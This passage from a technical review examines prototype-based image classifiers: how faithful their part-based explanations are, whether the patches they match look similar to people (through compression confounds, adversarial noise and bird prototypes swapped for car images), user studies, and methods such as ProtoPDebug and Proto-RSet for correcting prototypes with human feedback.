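| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% |

The figures without retraining exaggerate the problem because the networks were trained on whole photographs, not isolated pieces. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points but regained all except 3.7 of them with retraining. ProtoPNet lost 40 and regained only 12, so its displayed regions probably contain too little information for its decisions. When Tomczyk and colleagues instead painted over a displayed region with the average colour, the evidence ProtoPNet attributed to that region was still 83.7% of the original.

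IsoPartFormer divides the bird into up to six parts and passes the patches of each one through the transformer separately. If $f_k$ is the resulting vector for part $k$ and $P_{ck}$ the prototype of that part for class $c$, the part contributes

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck})-1\big)$$

to the logit, where $w_k$ is the share of the bird that the part covers and $s$ is a learned scale. With $s=20$, a part that covers 30% of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9 contributes −0.6. A perfect match contributes zero, so the network chooses the class with the fewest deductions.

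Some evidence comes from the combination of two parts, such as the colours of the head and wings. IsoPartFormer therefore also computes a term for each pair of parts, using only the patches of those two parts. The logit is the sum of the part and pair terms. The model explains a prediction by showing how much each term favours the predicted species over the average of the next three.

Tomczyk and colleagues checked these explanations by removing parts from 200 test photographs. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with 0.17 for the transformer version of ProtoPNet and 0.34 for the best competitor. They also replaced single parts with the same part from another species. On the datasets with closely related classes, the new part's term then favoured the species it came from in 57% to 80% of cases, and the terms of the other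 parts hardly changed.

Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on birds and by up to 3.2 on aircraft. PixPNet lost more with its smallest receptive fields, but IsoPartFormer starts from a very large pretrained transformer, and nobody has shown that a convolutional network could do the same with so small a loss. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people predicted IsoPartFormer's decisions correctly 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer, at 33.3%.

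The guarantee applies only after a separate step has divided the bird into parts. That step uses features of the whole photograph, so pixels outside the head can still affect which patches count as the head and how much weight the head gets. IsoPartFormer also loses the benefit of projection, because its prototypes are learned vectors and people instead see the closest matching parts from training photographs.

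## Whether patches the network finds similar look similar to people

The last premise in the case for built-in prototypes is that patches the network finds similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that prototypes explain a decision only if the network and people find the same patches similar. Otherwise a person has to interpret the patch vectors, which the prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

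Patches that the network finds similar can look different to people for two reasons. The patches may share a property that the network responds to and the person overlooks, such as a dotted pattern when the person is looking at the colour. The explanation is then incomplete, but a caption naming the property would complete it. Or the patches may share nothing that a person could name, so no caption would help.

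### Properties that people overlook

JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose half of the 200 species in CUB-200, heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species, and trained three ProtoPNets. The traces therefore indicated which half of the species a bird in the training photographs belonged to.

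For compressed test photographs, the displays looked sensible, with parts of birds matched to similar parts. But when the researchers gave the networks the same photographs without compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply in their examples, and other prototypes often replaced it as the best match. The matches had depended partly on the compression, which nobody could have learned from the displays. The table gives the accuracy of the three networks and of three others trained with the remedy described below it.

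| Underlying network | Test photographs compressed like the training ones | Original test photographs | Original test photographs, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Half of the test photographs are the same in the first two columns, because their species were never compressed. If the networks labelled about 80% of those photographs correctly, they labelled only 9% to 18% of the others correctly.

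The remedy was to compress each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species. This made the similarities less erratic, though compression still affected them. It reduced accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points compared with ordinary ProtoPNets. But people would only think to do this if they already suspected that compression was affecting the similarities.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, search for overlooked properties more systematically. (Nauta later led the work on PIP-Net.) They alter a photograph in five ways, one at a time. They shift its hues, weaken its colours, lower its contrast, distort its shapes with a wave pattern, or smooth away its texture. If $g_k$ is the similarity between a prototype and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_k$ the similarity at the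 same location after a change of hue, the difference $g_k - \hat g_k$ measures how much hue mattered for that match. The importance of hue for the prototype in general is the weighted average

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k-\hat g_k)}{\sum_k g_k}$$

over all training photographs. The weights are necessary because most photographs don't contain the part at all. For example, if three photographs have similarities of 4, 2 and 0.2, and the change of hue lowers them by 2, 1 and 0, the plain average is 1, but the weighted average is 1.6.

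Nauta and colleagues applied this to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet trained on CUB-200. The scores often confirmed what a person would guess, but some prototypes were misleading. One showed the red webbed feet of a water bird, and a person would probably take it to represent webbed feet. But hue mattered most, and the closest matches from other species had red feet without webbing. Another showed a red eye, but hue had little importance. Its closest matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

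The scores also differed among prototypes that look alike. Of four such prototypes for a photograph of a white pelican, one depended on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

These scores depend on how strongly the researchers alter the photographs. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five alterations so that each changed the network's features by the same amount on average, which makes the comparison fairer but still somewhat arbitrary. Smoothing away texture can also change shapes slightly. To show that the scores are stable, the researchers compared scores from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference. However, they give tiny p-values, which would normally mean that the scores do differ. The closest matches from other species are better evidence, because anybody can see the red feet in them.

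The method can identify only the properties that someone includes in the test. Compression is not one of the five properties, but adding it as a sixth alteration would probably have exposed the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues created.

### Matches with nothing nameable in common

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. They started with a correctly labelled photograph in which the prototype matched the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would raise the similarity at the stomach and lower it at the head, maximising

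$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the prototype's similarity at location $i$, $S$ contains the original locations and $T$ the target locations. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the photograph looked the same to a person. The network still named the right species, but it now found the prototype of the head more similar to the stomach than it had been to the real head.

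The researchers tested how often this works on 200 correctly labelled photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a success if they moved at least one of the five to a different place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks on photographs with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34.

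Requiring only one success in five attempts is a lenient standard, and noise like this almost never occurs by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the result very surprising, because ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to such noise too. The result proves that patches can be close in feature space without any visible resemblance, but it can't show how many everyday matches lack that resemblance.

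#### Birds classified with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, used real photographs instead of noise. They worked with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. Each prototype consists of up to four patch vectors, which ProtoViT compares with the vectors of a new image by measuring the angle between them.

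They first trained ProtoViT to recognise the birds in CUB-200. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar vectors they could find in photographs of cars, and trained the network further so that it adapted to the new prototypes. In a separate test, they took the replacements from bird species that CUB-200 doesn't contain. The table shows how accurately three versions of the network labelled birds, averaged over five runs.

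| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Baniecki and Biecek illustrate the result with a DeiT-Small network, which they report is 85% accurate, slightly above the average in the table. Its explanations match a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4, and black wings to black car doors.

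Swapping birds for cars lowered the accuracy of the two larger networks by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. This may be because a large collection of photographs contains a vector close to almost any prototype, whatever the photographs show. If so, the replacement would hardly move the prototypes in feature space, and the network would work much as before with different pictures attached. The small drop is therefore not enough to conclude that the pictures carry no meaning.

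Another result fits this second explanation. In a simpler version of the experiment, Baniecki and Biecek randomly divided the cars among the bird species and allowed each prototype to come only from the cars assigned to its species. Accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%. With fewer cars to choose from, the closest vector would be less close, so the position of a prototype seems to matter, although the two versions also differed in training. A stricter test would use random vectors as prototypes, because 2,000 similarities to almost any vectors might be enough to tell birds apart once the final layer has adapted.

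Even if the second explanation is right, a picture is a poor label for a vector. When a wing and a car door both lie close to the same prototype, a person can't tell what the prototype represents from either picture alone, but might be able to from the two together. Both are black, which may explain the match, and blackness is a property that a person can name and test by recolouring the wing. Baniecki and Biecek notice such shared colours but warn against trusting them too much, because people who expect two pictures to have something in common will usually find it.

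The result may also be specific to transformers, in which the vector for a headlight can contain information about the whole car. In a convolutional network with small receptive fields, it might be harder to find a car patch whose vector is close to that of a bird's eye.

### How often people accept ordinary matches

For *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Omid Davoodi and two colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge unaltered matches. They trained six prototype networks, all based on ResNet-18, on images of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs. They also included ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. Because ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover more than the matching region, the researchers outlined the region itself.

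In one task, people saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that marked identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else. They could also answer "both" or "none". In another task, they saw two pairs of images, each containing a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and chose the pair whose marked regions were conceptually closer, again with the options "both" and "none". The matches came from prototypes that were important for the network's decision. (For ACE, each pair showed two patches of the same concept.)

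In a third task, people saw the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph, along with the strength of each match and a number standing for the class. They then guessed which class the network had chosen.

| Method | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people accepted | Decisions people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
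| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet designed to learn more coherent prototypes, but people liked its prototypes least. Davoodi and colleagues explain that one of SPARROW's training terms pulls prototypes towards frequent patches, which often show background.

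People accepted fewer than half of the matches for every method, including TesNet, whose prototypes they almost always found good. Looking only at a trained network's prototypes therefore gives too favourable an impression. For example, people accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches. This agrees with the earlier finding that few of ProtoTree's prototypes consistently match the same body part.

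The percentages are harder to interpret than the gap between the two tasks. Someone choosing randomly among the four answers would accept each pair half the time, so 43% is not an absolute measure of similarity. It would help to know how often people accept pairs that other people chose. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW did worse than ProtoPNet partly because they mark smaller regions, which are less likely to look similar by accident.

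They attribute the poor matches to training that rewards a network for telling classes apart, which doesn't require good matches. If a photograph of a fox has a squared distance of 9 from the fox prototype and 12 from the wolf prototype, the network classifies it correctly, even though the photograph may not look like either prototype. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with only seven prototypes, one for each class, even though the matches were very dissimilar.

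People guessed ProtoPNet's decisions correctly 96% of the time, but this doesn't show that they saw the similarities it found, because they could have looked for the class number that appeared most often among the strongest matches without comparing any pictures. The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. People can evidently follow how a ProtoPNet adds up its evidence even when they don't see why a patch counts as evidence.

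### Correcting prototypes with human feedback

When a person recognises that a prototype represents the wrong thing, they can try to change the network. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, do this for confounds, which are features that accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it, such as the branches behind a bird. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows a person the training photographs that each prototype matches best. The person can forbid a matching patch or mark it as worth keeping, and training then continues with two additional terms. The term for forbidden patches is

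$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\; f\in F_y} s(p,f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototype parts of class $y$, $F_y$ the forbidden patch vectors for that class, and $s$ is the similarity. It penalises the strongest match between any part of a class and any forbidden patch. The other term rewards similarity to the patches worth keeping.

In a test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. After a person had forbidden one example of each square, the network did as well as one trained on photographs without squares. An older method that requires people to mark irrelevant pixels did worse, even when they had marked every training photograph.

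Natural backgrounds were harder to correct for. Among five species with especially misleading backgrounds, forbidding tree branches made one prototype switch to a chain that also appeared in the photographs. After two rounds of corrections, all the prototypes were acceptable. The average F1 score, which combines how many birds of a species the network finds with how often its identifications of that species are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of prototype activation on relevant pixels rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

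Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The network had relied on traces of how the images were made and labelled. On X-rays from other collections, its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still poor. If the score counts only positive cases, calling every X-ray positive would give 0.51.

#### Choosing among networks that are equally accurate

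ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round. Proto-RSet, by Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoids this by keeping the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and changing only the final weights. (Donnelly also led the work on Deformable ProtoPNet.) Many different weights classify the training images almost equally well. If $w^*$ is the best set of weights and $\ell$ the training loss, Proto-RSet approximates all the sets whose loss stays below a limit $\theta$ by

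$$\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$. Removing a prototype means finding weights in this collection that are zero for that prototype.

Suppose that the best weights for two prototypes are 2 and 1, and that the loss is allowed to rise by at most 1. Let $H$ have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, as it might if the two prototypes usually match the same photographs. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second unchanged would raise the loss by 2, which is too much. But if the second weight rises to 2.8, the loss rises by only 0.38, so the first prototype can be removed. In a real example, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

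In a user study, 31 people without special training each removed an average of about 81 prototypes that had learned coloured squares. Computation took 2.1 minutes per person, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point on average.

#### Truer or only more agreeable

After a correction, a network may stop displaying a confound but still use it to classify images. A patch vector can depend on pixels far outside its patch, so a network could avoid ProtoPDebug's penalty by detecting the coloured square through the vector of a nearby wing. People would approve of the displayed wing, but the explanation would be less accurate than before. Testing the network on photographs without squares can reveal this. ProtoPDebug passed such a test, so the network in that experiment had most likely stopped relying on the squares.

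Human approval alone is much weaker evidence of what the network uses. *This looks like what?* lists a reward model based on human feedback as a remedy for prototypes that don't match human preferences. Such a model learns which prototypes people like, but people can't tell from a patch whether the network uses the features they like. The same caution applies to splitting prototypes until they look consistent, as Michalski and colleagues do.

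People can also be wrong about what counts as a confound. Donnelly and colleagues used Proto-RSet on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes seemed to duplicate others or to mark something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet warned that every set of weights in its collection required the tenth. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

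Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as protection against an unreasonable request. The prototype may represent something medically relevant that its picture fails to show. But it may also represent a confound that occurs throughout the dataset, in which case the warning would help keep the confound in the model, because Proto-RSet selects weights only by how well they fit the training data. Testing the model on photographs from other clinics could help distinguish these possibilities. If removing the prototype lowered accuracy there too, the prototype would probably represent something real about the lesions, and its picture would have misled the people who wanted to remove it.
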